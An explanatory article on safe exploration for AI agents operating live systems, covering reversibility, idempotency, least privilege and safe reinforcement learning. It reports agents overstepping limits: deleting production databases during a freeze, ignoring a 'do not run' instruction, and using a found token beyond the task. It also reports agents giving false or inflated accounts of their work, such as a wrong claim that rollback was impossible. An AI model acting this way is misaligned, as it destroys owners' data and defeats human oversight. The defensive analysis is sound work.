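# Safe exploration on live production systems: observing before acting, and telling which actions change system state

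## Exploration, live systems and the kinds of action an agent can take

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how a system behaves by acting on it without doing lasting damage. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and early work concerned machines such as robot helicopters. The same problem now arises when language models use tools to operate databases, server clusters and cloud accounts. Many of these are production systems, meaning running systems that real users or customers depend on, as opposed to test copies. A language model used this way is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes and chooses its next action. An agent rarely knows beforehand how a particular system behaves. Some of the actions that would teach it this would also break the system, which customers are using while it learns.

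Engineers and researchers have proposed four main remedies. The agent can observe the system before changing anything, or act only within limits shown to be safe. It can also work on a copy or keep a way to undo its changes, and it can ask a person before a risky step. Most of these depend on telling harmful actions from harmless ones before they run.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe a learning agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which the system is in some state *s* at each step. The agent picks an action *a*, the system moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives a numerical reward *r*(*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on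 how the system got there. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(*a* | *s*), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to respect certain safety constraints, both during training and afterwards.

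A computer system's state is everything that could affect what happens next, including database rows, running programs and queued requests. An agent sees only part of this state.

At the start the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards, so at each step it has to choose whether to exploit, taking the action that has worked best so far, or explore, taking another action to learn what it does. Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* that an agent that only exploits will keep repeating the same action in a state and may never find a better one. The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy rule, in which the agent acts at random on a small fraction ε of steps and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

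### The assumption that mistakes are survivable

Random actions are harmless in a board game but may cause harm elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) found that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions".

Suppose an agent has 20 actions, one of which is fatal, and acts at random on 5% of steps. If it takes the fatal action only on random steps, the risk per step is 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. The chance of surviving *n* steps is 0.9975ⁿ, which is 78% after 100 steps and about 8% after 1,000. Cutting the random share to 0.5% only delays the failure, with survival at 78% after 1,000 steps and about 8% after 10,000. Learning does not help, because this agent can discover which action is fatal only by taking it. The usual proofs that such a learner ends up with the best policy also require it to keep trying every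 action indefinitely, which makes it certain to take the fatal one eventually.

Those proofs hold because they assume that an agent can always recover from its mistakes. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) identifies this assumption as ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state or, informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A helicopter crash violates the assumption because the helicopter can't fly back to the pad. The paper objects that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

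The assumption also comes in less obvious forms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists several. Some theories assume the agent is reset to its starting state at intervals. Others judge the agent only on how well it does from whatever state it has reached, so an agent that ruins everything on its first step can still score perfectly from then on. Plaut and colleagues also show why some assumption is unavoidable, with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. No learning rule can guarantee a good result here, so the missing information has to come from something other than trying the actions, such as prior knowledge or a person to ask. Formal methods of safe exploration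 supply it as assumptions about how the system behaves.

### An online shop with a slow checkout

Suppose an online shop runs its programs on a cluster, a group of servers that work together, and keeps its orders in a database. Checkout has become slow, and the owners have told an agent to find out why. Only some of the mistakes the agent could make here can be undone. A server that it restarts will come back, but an email that it sends to ten thousand customers can't be recalled.

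Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) present a usable scale for this distinction in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They built a simulated office, and a simulated shop for testing, and labelled every tool in them as pure, read, write or destructive. The table sorts a dozen of the checkout agent's possible actions on the same scale. Its last column covers repetition, which is a separate matter.

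| Effect on the system | Action | Same state if done twice? |
|---|---|---|
| Computes only | Convert the times in a log extract to local time | Yes |
| Computes only | Average the checkout times already fetched | Yes |
| Reads | Read the checkout program's logs | Yes |
| Reads | Query the last hour's orders | Yes |
| Reads | List each server's memory use | Yes |
| Changes reversibly | Set the checkout program's memory limit to 4 GB | Yes |
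| Changes reversibly | Start one more copy of the checkout program | No, a second copy starts |
| Changes reversibly | Add a named index, a lookup aid, to the orders table | Yes, the database refuses a duplicate |
| Changes reversibly | Restart a server | Yes for the server, though each restart cuts off more customers |
| Changes irreversibly | Drop the orders table, deleting it and its rows, with no backup | Yes |
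| Changes irreversibly | Email customers an apology | No |
| Changes irreversibly | Charge a card again after a payment seems to have failed | No |

The first two steps contain read-only actions, whose purpose is to return information or just to compute something, while leaving the system's state unchanged. The other two contain mutating actions, which change that state. A mutating action is destructive if nobody can take it back. Kovalenko and Redchych include actions that reach other people or move money, as well as deletions, drawing the line "by consequence, not by mechanism". Sending an email, for example, only adds a message to a mailbox, but it can't be taken back once the recipients have read it.

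Their scheme sets a rule for each step. An agent should not repeat a read unless something has changed since the last one. It should read the state it is about to alter before making a reversible change, and it should propose a destructive change and wait for the user to confirm before making it.

The four-step scale is a simplification. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve steps, from reading a record to creating further agents, which it describes as "amplifying" rather than as easy or hard to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable when the earlier state can't be restored exactly but a second action can offset the first, as a refund offsets a charge. The four-step scale counts a server restart as reversible because the server comes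 back, even though the checkouts in progress are lost. Waghmare and Sufi instead put changes to a system's availability under "hard to recover".

They also set three conditions for calling an action restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Changing the memory limit meets all three if the agent noted the old value. Changing a product's price can meet the first two, but it fails the third as soon as a customer sees the new price. Even when an undo is possible, it can do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from saved copies after a second writer had edited them, they erased the second writer's work every time.

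Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting language models to external tools. They marked 62% as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they marked 115, more than half, as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, about half changed, nearly always to a more severe label. The exact boundaries between categories are open to dispute, but few of the tools that change something look easy to undo.

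### Doing the same thing twice

An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Idempotence doesn't determine how harmful an action is or how easily it can be undone. Dropping the orders table is idempotent but disastrous, while starting another copy of the checkout program is not idempotent, but the agent can undo it by stopping the extra copy. Idempotence can also depend on how a change is worded. "Set the limit to 4 GB" is idempotent and "raise the limit by 1 GB" is not, although the first run of each may have the same effect.

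*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses "idempotent" differently, for actions that do not modify the world at all, such as reading a file. These actions are also idempotent in the ordinary sense, but so is dropping a table, and a reader who took "idempotent" to mean "harmless" could destroy data.

Idempotence matters because networks lose messages. If an agent charges a customer's card and the request times out, the charge may never have happened, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or the request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on cases like these in simulated services. When checking the records could show what had happened, the strongest models, instructed to do everything exactly once, made a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes. They made a duplicate in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its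 way, and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice.

A more careful model would not have closed that gap. Li proves this by comparing a case in which the request is lost with one in which it is delayed. In both, the agent sees a timeout and then finds no charge in the records. An agent that always finishes the job must resend the request in the first case. Since it cannot tell the cases apart, it also resends in the second, and the customer pays twice. Waiting before resending helps only if the maximum delay is known.

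The reliable way to prevent duplicate writes is to have the service recognize repeated requests. The agent attaches a label, called an idempotency key, to a request, and the service carries out the request with that key at most once, however often it arrives. When Li let every write accept a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents' own reports were not a reliable way to detect duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had one.

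### Two kinds of learning agent

A classical reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, which changes its weights, the numerical parameters of its model. A language-model agent working on the shop normally has fixed weights, so what it discovers goes into its context. The context is the text the model reads before choosing each action: the task, the commands so far, and their output. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) counts this as learning only if the context contains evidence that can change later decisions. An agent that finds payment timeouts in the logs and therefore checks the payment service meets this condition, but one that works through a fixed checklist does not.

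The MDP fits both kinds of agent. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) treats a learning algorithm as simply a mapping from histories to choices of action, and a model with fixed weights can compute such a mapping. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) is more cautious. It distinguishes acting and observing from having a predictive model that improves, and an improvement that exists only in the context is lost when the context runs out of room. Its argument also applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, since the standard method changes the weights between training episodes, not within them.

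*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) directly compares two places to store an agent's experience, its context and its weights. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempted 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and was scored on each task before it could learn from that task. Without memory, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%.

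The gain had a side effect that matters for live systems. Agents with past attempts in context looked things up less, and they often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying the result. Weight updates partly restored those habits, but they relied on the agent making 16 attempts at a time, each in a fresh session of the environment. The shop can't do this on its live system, where every attempt would act on the same orders table.

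Both kinds of agent act on the same world. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's own state, which an operator can always roll back by truncating the context, from the state of the world, which may be impossible to roll back. Model weights can also be rolled back, but reloading yesterday's copy of the model does not restore a database table that it dropped today.

The two differ most in what they know at the start. A language model has been trained on the manuals, so it doesn't have to drop a table to learn what dropping does, and it has no built-in rate of random actions. Small risks still compound. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a fatal misjudgement, the chance of getting through 10,000 actions is about 37%. The manuals also cover only databases in general, so the agent has to find out on the spot whether this shop's orders table has a backup, or whether a restart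 empties customers' baskets.

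## The case for looking first and granting write access separately

The checkout agent can answer both questions by reading. The backup schedule shows whether a copy of the orders table exists, and the code shows where the shop keeps customers' baskets. The owners can therefore give the agent read-only access while it finds out what is wrong, then separately grant write access for the particular change that its reading has shown to be necessary.

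### Why diagnosis and repair need different permissions

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that helps to run online services, includes an example that fits the slow checkout well. A new version of a payment program stores objects in memory and never clears them. As the memory fills, the program keeps stalling to free space, which slows payments. The checkout program then retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the payment program may help for a while, but only a return to the previous version removes the fault. An agent could trace this chain from memory graphs, request records and the list of recent releases, without changing anything.

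An agent with write access might well restart the slow program first, because that stops the slowness. But the restart would also clear the memory that held the best evidence of the cause. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that acting on a system changes the information available for later decisions.

Diagnosing the problem first also reduces how much access the agent needs. Before the diagnosis, nobody knows which change the system requires, so a permission has to cover every repair that might be needed. Afterward, the permission can be limited to one action on one program, such as returning the payment program to its previous version.

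Agents often misdiagnose failures, and a wrong diagnosis does less harm when the agent can only read. Zhao and colleagues report that on OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 failures, agents named the right service in 76% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 21%. A read-only agent that gets the cause wrong wastes an engineer's time, whereas an agent with write access may already have changed a working part while trying to repair it.

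Another reason to start with read-only access is that logs contain text from outsiders, such as delivery notes, where customers can type anything. Zhao and colleagues warn that such text can contain instructions that steer an agent's choice of tools. A read-only agent can still be misled by them, but it can't delete anything as a result.

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished permission to read from permission to write in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their eight design principles, which Levchenko reprinted in *Principles* (2017) for a university security course, include least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said its main benefit is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, which are usually what an agent's owner has to fear. Diagnosing a problem is a separate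 job from repairing it and rarely requires write access.

Two of their other principles matter here. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse everything except what someone has expressly permitted. If the owner forgets to permit a harmless action, the agent runs into a refusal and somebody soon notices, whereas if the owner forgets to put a harmful action on a list of forbidden ones, nothing looks wrong until the agent takes it. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object.

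### Four ways to keep an agent to reading

The weakest restriction is an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start. It takes almost no effort to add, and it prevents mistakes the model would make only because it didn't know what the owner wanted. But nothing outside the model enforces it. Kovalenko and Redchych told Qwen3-4B, a small open model working in their simulated office, to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. In 498 tasks, it still made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email.

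A planning mode moves the restriction into the host, the application that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. While the mode is on, the host is supposed to allow only reading, and the agent drafts a plan for the user to approve. If the model ignores its instructions and tries to change something, the host should block it. However, bugs in the host's code can defeat this protection. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), describes a December 2025 case involving the coding tool Cursor. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. It deleted files and terminated running programs. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Crane was an angry customer retelling someone else's accident, but the team member's acknowledgement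 is specific. Even a planning mode that works restricts the agent only until the user approves the plan.

A list of permitted tools can last for the whole session. The checkout agent might get tools that fetch logs and list servers, but none that restart or delete anything. Zhao and colleagues recommend read tools as the default, with a separate program between the agent and the platform to check each call. The list doesn't prevent changes if it includes a tool general enough to do what the missing ones do. For example, an agent with a command shell can send any request that the network and the available passwords allow, and a database tool that accepts any query will accept one that drops a table.

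The strongest of the four is a read-only credential. A credential is the password or token a program sends with each request, which the database or cloud service checks to see what the program is allowed to do. If the credential is read-only, the database refuses any write, regardless of which tool sent it or what the model was trying to do.

This protection has a gap too, because the database checks the credential and not the agent presenting it. Configuration files and logs often contain tokens, and a diagnosing agent looks in both. If it finds a token with write access, it can make changes even though it was only given permission to read. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise keeping credentials and general-purpose shells away from the model. A read-only credential also doesn't prevent any harm that reading itself can cause.

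### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

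The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. The freeze had not removed the agent's write access to it. Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode.

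A read-only credential for the live database would have prevented this loss. It would not have blocked any legitimate work, because the agent had no legitimate changes to make during the freeze. At other times, read-only access would be too strict for an agent whose job is to build an application. Separate development and production databases suit that job better, as long as the agent's credentials work only on the development copy.

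### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane's own company, PocketOS, makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The simple policy fits its accident less well, because the agent used a credential that no one had given it for the task.

Crane dates the accident to the afternoon of Friday, 24 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, implies that it happened on Saturday, the day Crane posted about it. Crane's date is better because Crane wrote in that post that the deletion had happened the day before.

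The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

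The backups seemed to have been lost with the volume, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars that morning, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The data had survived. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The delete request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway's chief executive told Leib that this took 30 minutes after contact with Crane. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry dated the following day, still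 lists "significant data loss" along with a 30-hour outage. The lasting harm was the disruption and the work of repairing it.

PocketOS did have instructions for the agent. The one the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program that manages versions of code, unless the user asked for them, but it did not mention storage volumes. The agent also said that it had guessed and broken its rules. Crane treats this statement as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible account after the fact. The Replit agent's statement about rollback was just as confident, but false.

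The token's scope was the restriction that mattered. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment, such as staging. Railway concedes that its token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious.

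Even by Railway's account, those narrower tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing production domains would have to work in production, so it could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Preventing that would have required limiting the kinds of operations the token could perform. Railway does offer such detailed permissions, but through a login route meant for outside applications.

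Giving the agent its own read-only credential would not have been enough, because it went looking for another. That would have prevented the loss only if the agent could not reach any credential that could change production. For the same reason, Abdelwahab overstates the case in writing that the fixed list of tools on Railway's MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The list restricts only agents that have no other route, and this agent sent its request straight to Railway's API. Railway has since delayed API deletions by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

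### What researchers have let agents do

Researchers have mostly limited their own agents to reading or advising. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. They classified each system by what it did in tests without a new human decision, and disregarded what its designers hoped it would do later.

| What the system did in tests | Number of systems |
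|---|---|
| Advised a person, who made every decision and change | 14 |
| Chose its own queries and investigated, but changed nothing | 6 |
| Made a change after a person had approved it | 0 |
| Made changes by itself within preset limits | 2 |

Of these systems, only Nissist and STRATUS made changes by themselves. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its tools support and leaving the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS, which can undo its changes, was tested in simulated environments. Neither has results from a controlled comparison, on a live production system, of both recovery and harmful side effects.

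This result supports caution about write access, but it doesn't show that read-only agents work well. None of the other 20 systems has controlled production evidence either. Zhao and colleagues found such evidence only for Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Narya has a fifteen-month production record and chooses from a small, fixed set of actions. The survey also excludes general coding agents like those at Replit and PocketOS, so its figures don't show how many agents have write access in practice.

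Evidence on how often an agent's changes do harm in production is missing because collecting it requires letting the agent make changes there. A read-only agent can follow live incidents while people do the repairs, and its diagnoses can be compared with theirs afterwards at little risk.

Better observation can also improve an agent considerably without new permissions. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment on a test system with deliberately introduced faults. A read-only agent that followed written procedures located the fault in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for an agent that chose its own steps.

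### A version of the rule that a program can check

"Look before you change anything" is too vague to test. Kovalenko and Redchych made it precise in EffectWorld, the simulated world that contains their office and shop. Each tool there declares its effect and which records it reads and writes. A tool that moves a calendar event, for example, declares that it reads and writes that event. A program can then replay everything the agent did and check that the agent followed the scheme's rules on reading the state before a write and getting the user's confirmation before a destructive call, and that it never repeated a write that isn't idempotent.

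The check needs no human or model as a judge. The checkout agent passes if it reads the current memory limit before setting it to 4 GB, and fails if it skips the read, even when 4 GB is right. The PocketOS deletion would have failed the confirmation condition.

The conditions don't rule out every mistake, though. The agent would pass even if someone else changed the memory limit between its read and its write, or if it read the right record but misunderstood it. The check also depends on the tools' declarations being correct.

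Kovalenko and Redchych also tried to train Qwen3-4B in the habit, using about 6,000 correct runs from the office and about 15,000 public examples of tool use. On new tasks of the same kinds, the model's success rate rose from 53% to 99%, and the unconfirmed destructive calls almost disappeared. On a harder set of office tasks, which included unfamiliar requests and irrelevant tools, violations of the three conditions fell from 0.15 to 0.004 per task.

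The results were worse in the simulated shop, whose tools the model had never seen in training. Its success rate there rose from 74% to 83%, but its unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. A model trained on an earlier version of the data made 37. The trained models also tended to change an order's delivery address without reading the order first, and their success on that task fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%.

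The model had probably learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive actions in general. It never saw the tools' declared effects. When the researchers added those effects to the descriptions and renamed some of the office tools in training, the count in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have judged the trained model better suited to the shop. The model was small, and larger ones may transfer such habits to new systems more reliably. But an owner seldom knows in advance whether a live system resembles the ones a model trained on, and a read-only credential works the same way whether or not it does.

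### The cost of waiting for a person

The obvious objection is that when a read-only agent finds a payment fault at three in the morning, it has to wake someone up to fix it, and customers can't pay in the meantime.

How much this matters depends on how long the wait is and how often bad accidents happen. Suppose that waiting for a person adds 15 minutes to each repair. The PocketOS disruption lasted about 30 hours, as long as the waits for 120 repairs combined. Counting only downtime, an agent that acts without waiting is better only if it causes an accident of that size less than once in 120 repairs. If the wait is three hours because everyone is asleep, the threshold is once in ten repairs. The objection is therefore much stronger for a small company with nobody on call at night than for one with engineers always on duty. This calculation leaves out lost data and the possibility that people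 approve a bad repair.

Write access can be granted in stages, so that a person doesn't have to make every repair forever. Zhao and colleagues propose that the agent first work on records of past incidents, then investigate live ones while people make the changes, and then carry out single changes that a person has approved. It gets a short list of actions it may take by itself only after repeated good results. The first action on that list should be one that is needed often, easy to reverse and easy to check automatically. For the online shop, starting one more copy of the checkout program would qualify. The owners should be ready to take the permission back, for instance if the agent's tools change or people start overriding the agent more often.

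### What AWS and Microsoft allow by default

The agents that two of the largest cloud companies sell for this work start with read access. When a customer activates AWS's DevOps Agent from the AWS support pages, AWS gives it read-only permissions to investigate the customer's account. At the end of 2025, AWS advised customers to grant nothing more.

AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) tested this feature three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The feature stays off until the customer sets up a second role for changes and switches it on. An operator must then approve every change, and AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources it affects. The agent will not delete databases, servers or other resources, even if the operator approves.

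The standard policy for that second role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits every action on every resource, except most actions in nine services that deal mainly with identities and accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on a list of forbidden actions like this. But AWS also keeps a list of the actions the agent supports, and the temporary credentials can include only those.

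Takayama encountered this second list immediately. In one staged fault, the repair required restoring a firewall rule. The policy permitted the action, but AWS's list did not include it, so the agent could not do it. The refusal was inconvenient but immediately visible, as the principle of fail-safe defaults predicts. In another staged fault, the agent restored a missing network route after a single click of approval.

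Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent also starts with read-only access. The customer must explicitly grant it write access to one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. The agent cannot delete anything. When it lacks permission for a repair, it can ask an administrator to authorize that one operation. Microsoft says the agent then returns to its own permissions.

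Both companies let people approve individual changes, an arrangement that none of the 22 systems in the survey had tested. The companies have good reasons for choosing it, but little published evidence shows how well it works.

Microsoft also lets the agent act without asking. Its *Run modes* page describes this as a separate setting from permissions, so the agent can act only if both allow it. The page gives "Review", in which the agent asks first, as the default. A mirrored copy, possibly of a different version, lists "Autonomous" as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. Where that default applies, a customer who grants write access but expects to approve each repair also has to change the run mode. Otherwise, the agent will make repairs during an incident without asking.

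## The case for acting within proven limits: safe exploration in reinforcement learning

Reading shows how a system has behaved so far, but not how it would behave under new conditions. Suppose an engineer has fixed the slow checkout, and the owners now wonder whether the checkout program needs all 4 GB of its memory. The logs cover only the time it ran with 4 GB. To find out what happens at 2 GB, someone has to lower the limit and watch.

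Researchers who work on safe exploration accept such experiments if something bounds the harm in advance, and they have developed four main ways to bound it. The agent can avoid states it can't return from, keep the average harm it causes below a limit, start from settings it knows to be safe and expand gradually, or send its actions through a program that replaces dangerous ones. Each method requires some initial knowledge of the system, which the owners of a live system may not have.

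### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel, who pointed out that a crashed helicopter can't fly back to the pad, built their method around the trip home. An agent may follow an exploring policy only if a second policy could bring it back to its home state, should somebody recall it at a random moment, with a probability of at least δ. The user chooses δ. In symbols, the exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r for which

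E[ Pr(the agent reaches *s*₀ from *S_T* by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here *s*₀ is the home state and *S_T* is the agent's state at the recall time *T*. The average E is taken over both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the system works.

Simpler definitions of safety fail, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with small counterexamples. Labelling each action safe or unsafe doesn't work, because the danger can depend on how often the agent takes it. For example, restarting a server once a day may be acceptable when restarting it every minute is not. Requiring only that some way back exists doesn't work either. If the route home runs left on one possible map and up on another, an agent that can't tell the maps apart may take the wrong one. Planning with the average of the maps also fails. If a door is open on one map and locked on the other, the average map shows a door that opens half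 the time, so trying it often enough seems certain to work, even though the door will never open if it is locked.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The agent plans with the average map but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step. In their terrain experiments, the penalty is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's estimate of the probability that a move is possible. The penalty is zero when the agent is certain and 0.18 when *p* is 0.9. The agent first computes the best way home from every state. It then picks the exploring policy from which it should learn the most while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ, takes one step, and recalculates with what it has observed.

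The safety rule was tested on a simulated rover crossing 2 square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never leave. An ordinary exploring agent soon got stuck this way, after reducing the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units. When the rule required a 98% chance of being able to return (δ = 0.98), the reduction was 7,680, and at δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. The rule improved exploration because a stuck rover can add little to its map. However, the setting that explored best also tolerated a 30% chance of not getting home, and at δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all.

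The method needs a rough map at the start, with realistic estimates of how wrong the map might be. It also needs a way to learn about a place before going there. The rover had height data from orbit and could measure nearby slopes from a distance. Similarly, before lowering the memory limit, an agent at the shop can check that the change can be undone.

### A limit on average cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, each action has a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), which measures harm. At the shop, the cost might be 1 for every checkout that fails. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward *J*(π) among those that satisfy

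*J_c*(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ *c*(*s_t*, *a_t*) ] ≤ *d*

where *d* is the limit and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later costs count for less.

For a small system whose probabilities are all known, this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve well. For larger or unknown systems, researchers usually turn the limit into a price. They write the Lagrangian

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*J_c*(π) − *d*)

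and train the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, λ acts as the price of a violation. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ by α(*J_c*(π) − *d*), where α is a small step size, and never lets it fall below zero. If the limit is 25 failed checkouts, the present policy causes 40, and α is 0.01, the price goes up by 0.15. If the policy causes only 10, the price goes down by the same amount.

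This method needs very little knowledge of the system because it learns from violations. The penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so customers are exposed to the violations it learns from. The penalty can also fluctuate, and *RECREG* (2026) found that a method of this family had trouble reducing violations in simulated robot tasks, probably for that reason.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy near the limit, including those the agent uses during training. Their algorithm estimates from recent experience how a change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then takes the most rewarding change that the estimate puts within the limit, provided that the new policy stays close to the old one. Closeness matters because the experience comes from states that the old policy visited, and the estimate gets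 worse as the new policy goes elsewhere. Even so, a step can overshoot. The proven bound is

*J_c*(new policy) ≤ *d* + √(2κ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where κ caps the distance between the two policies. The quantity ε is the largest effect, in any one state, that the new choice of action has on expected future cost. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.01, the possible overshoot is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is only 0.01 failed checkouts, the bound still allows 14 above the limit. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit, if the first policy is within it, but judged its steps too small to be practical.

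Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can do serious harm, because the limit applies to an average. If the limit is an average of 25 failed checkouts a day, a policy that causes none on 99 days and 2,500 on the hundredth satisfies it. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise warns that limits on a robot's expected cost can still permit individual violations. The best policy may even be one that uses up the whole allowance. Kushwaha and colleagues note that it sometimes has to choose at random between actions to land exactly on the limit.

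Benchmarks can define "safe" loosely. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each. They counted a policy as safe if its cost stayed below 25 per episode. On tasks that add one point of cost for each step in violation, a policy could break the rule on 24 steps of every episode and still count as safe. A Lagrangian method met the limit most often, in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but earned low rewards. The worst method met it in 6. These results cover only the finished policies, not what happened during training.

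### Growing a safe set from measurements

A more cautious approach starts with settings that already work and uses measurements to show that nearby settings will work too. Sui and colleagues introduced it in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for choosing settings that an agent can switch between freely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended it to agents that have to move from state to state, with an algorithm called SafeMDP.

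Both rely on the idea that safety changes gradually. Let *h* be the lowest acceptable value of some safety measure and *L* the fastest rate at which that measure can change. The agent may try a new setting *s* if it has a safe setting *s′* for which

*l*(*s′*) − *L* × distance(*s*, *s′*) ≥ *h*

where *l*(*s′*) is a cautious estimate of the measure at *s′*, low enough that the true value is very probably higher.

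The memory limit is a simple example. Headroom is the share of the checkout program's capacity left over at the busiest hour, and with a limit of 4 GB it is 0.30. The owners want it never to fall below 0.05, and they believe it changes by at most 0.1 per GB. Headroom can therefore fall by 0.25, which allows a reduction of 2.5 GB, so the agent may try any setting down to 1.5 GB. It tries 2 GB and measures a headroom of 0.12. That is 0.07 above the minimum, which allows a further reduction of 0.7 GB, so the safe set now extends to 1.3 GB.

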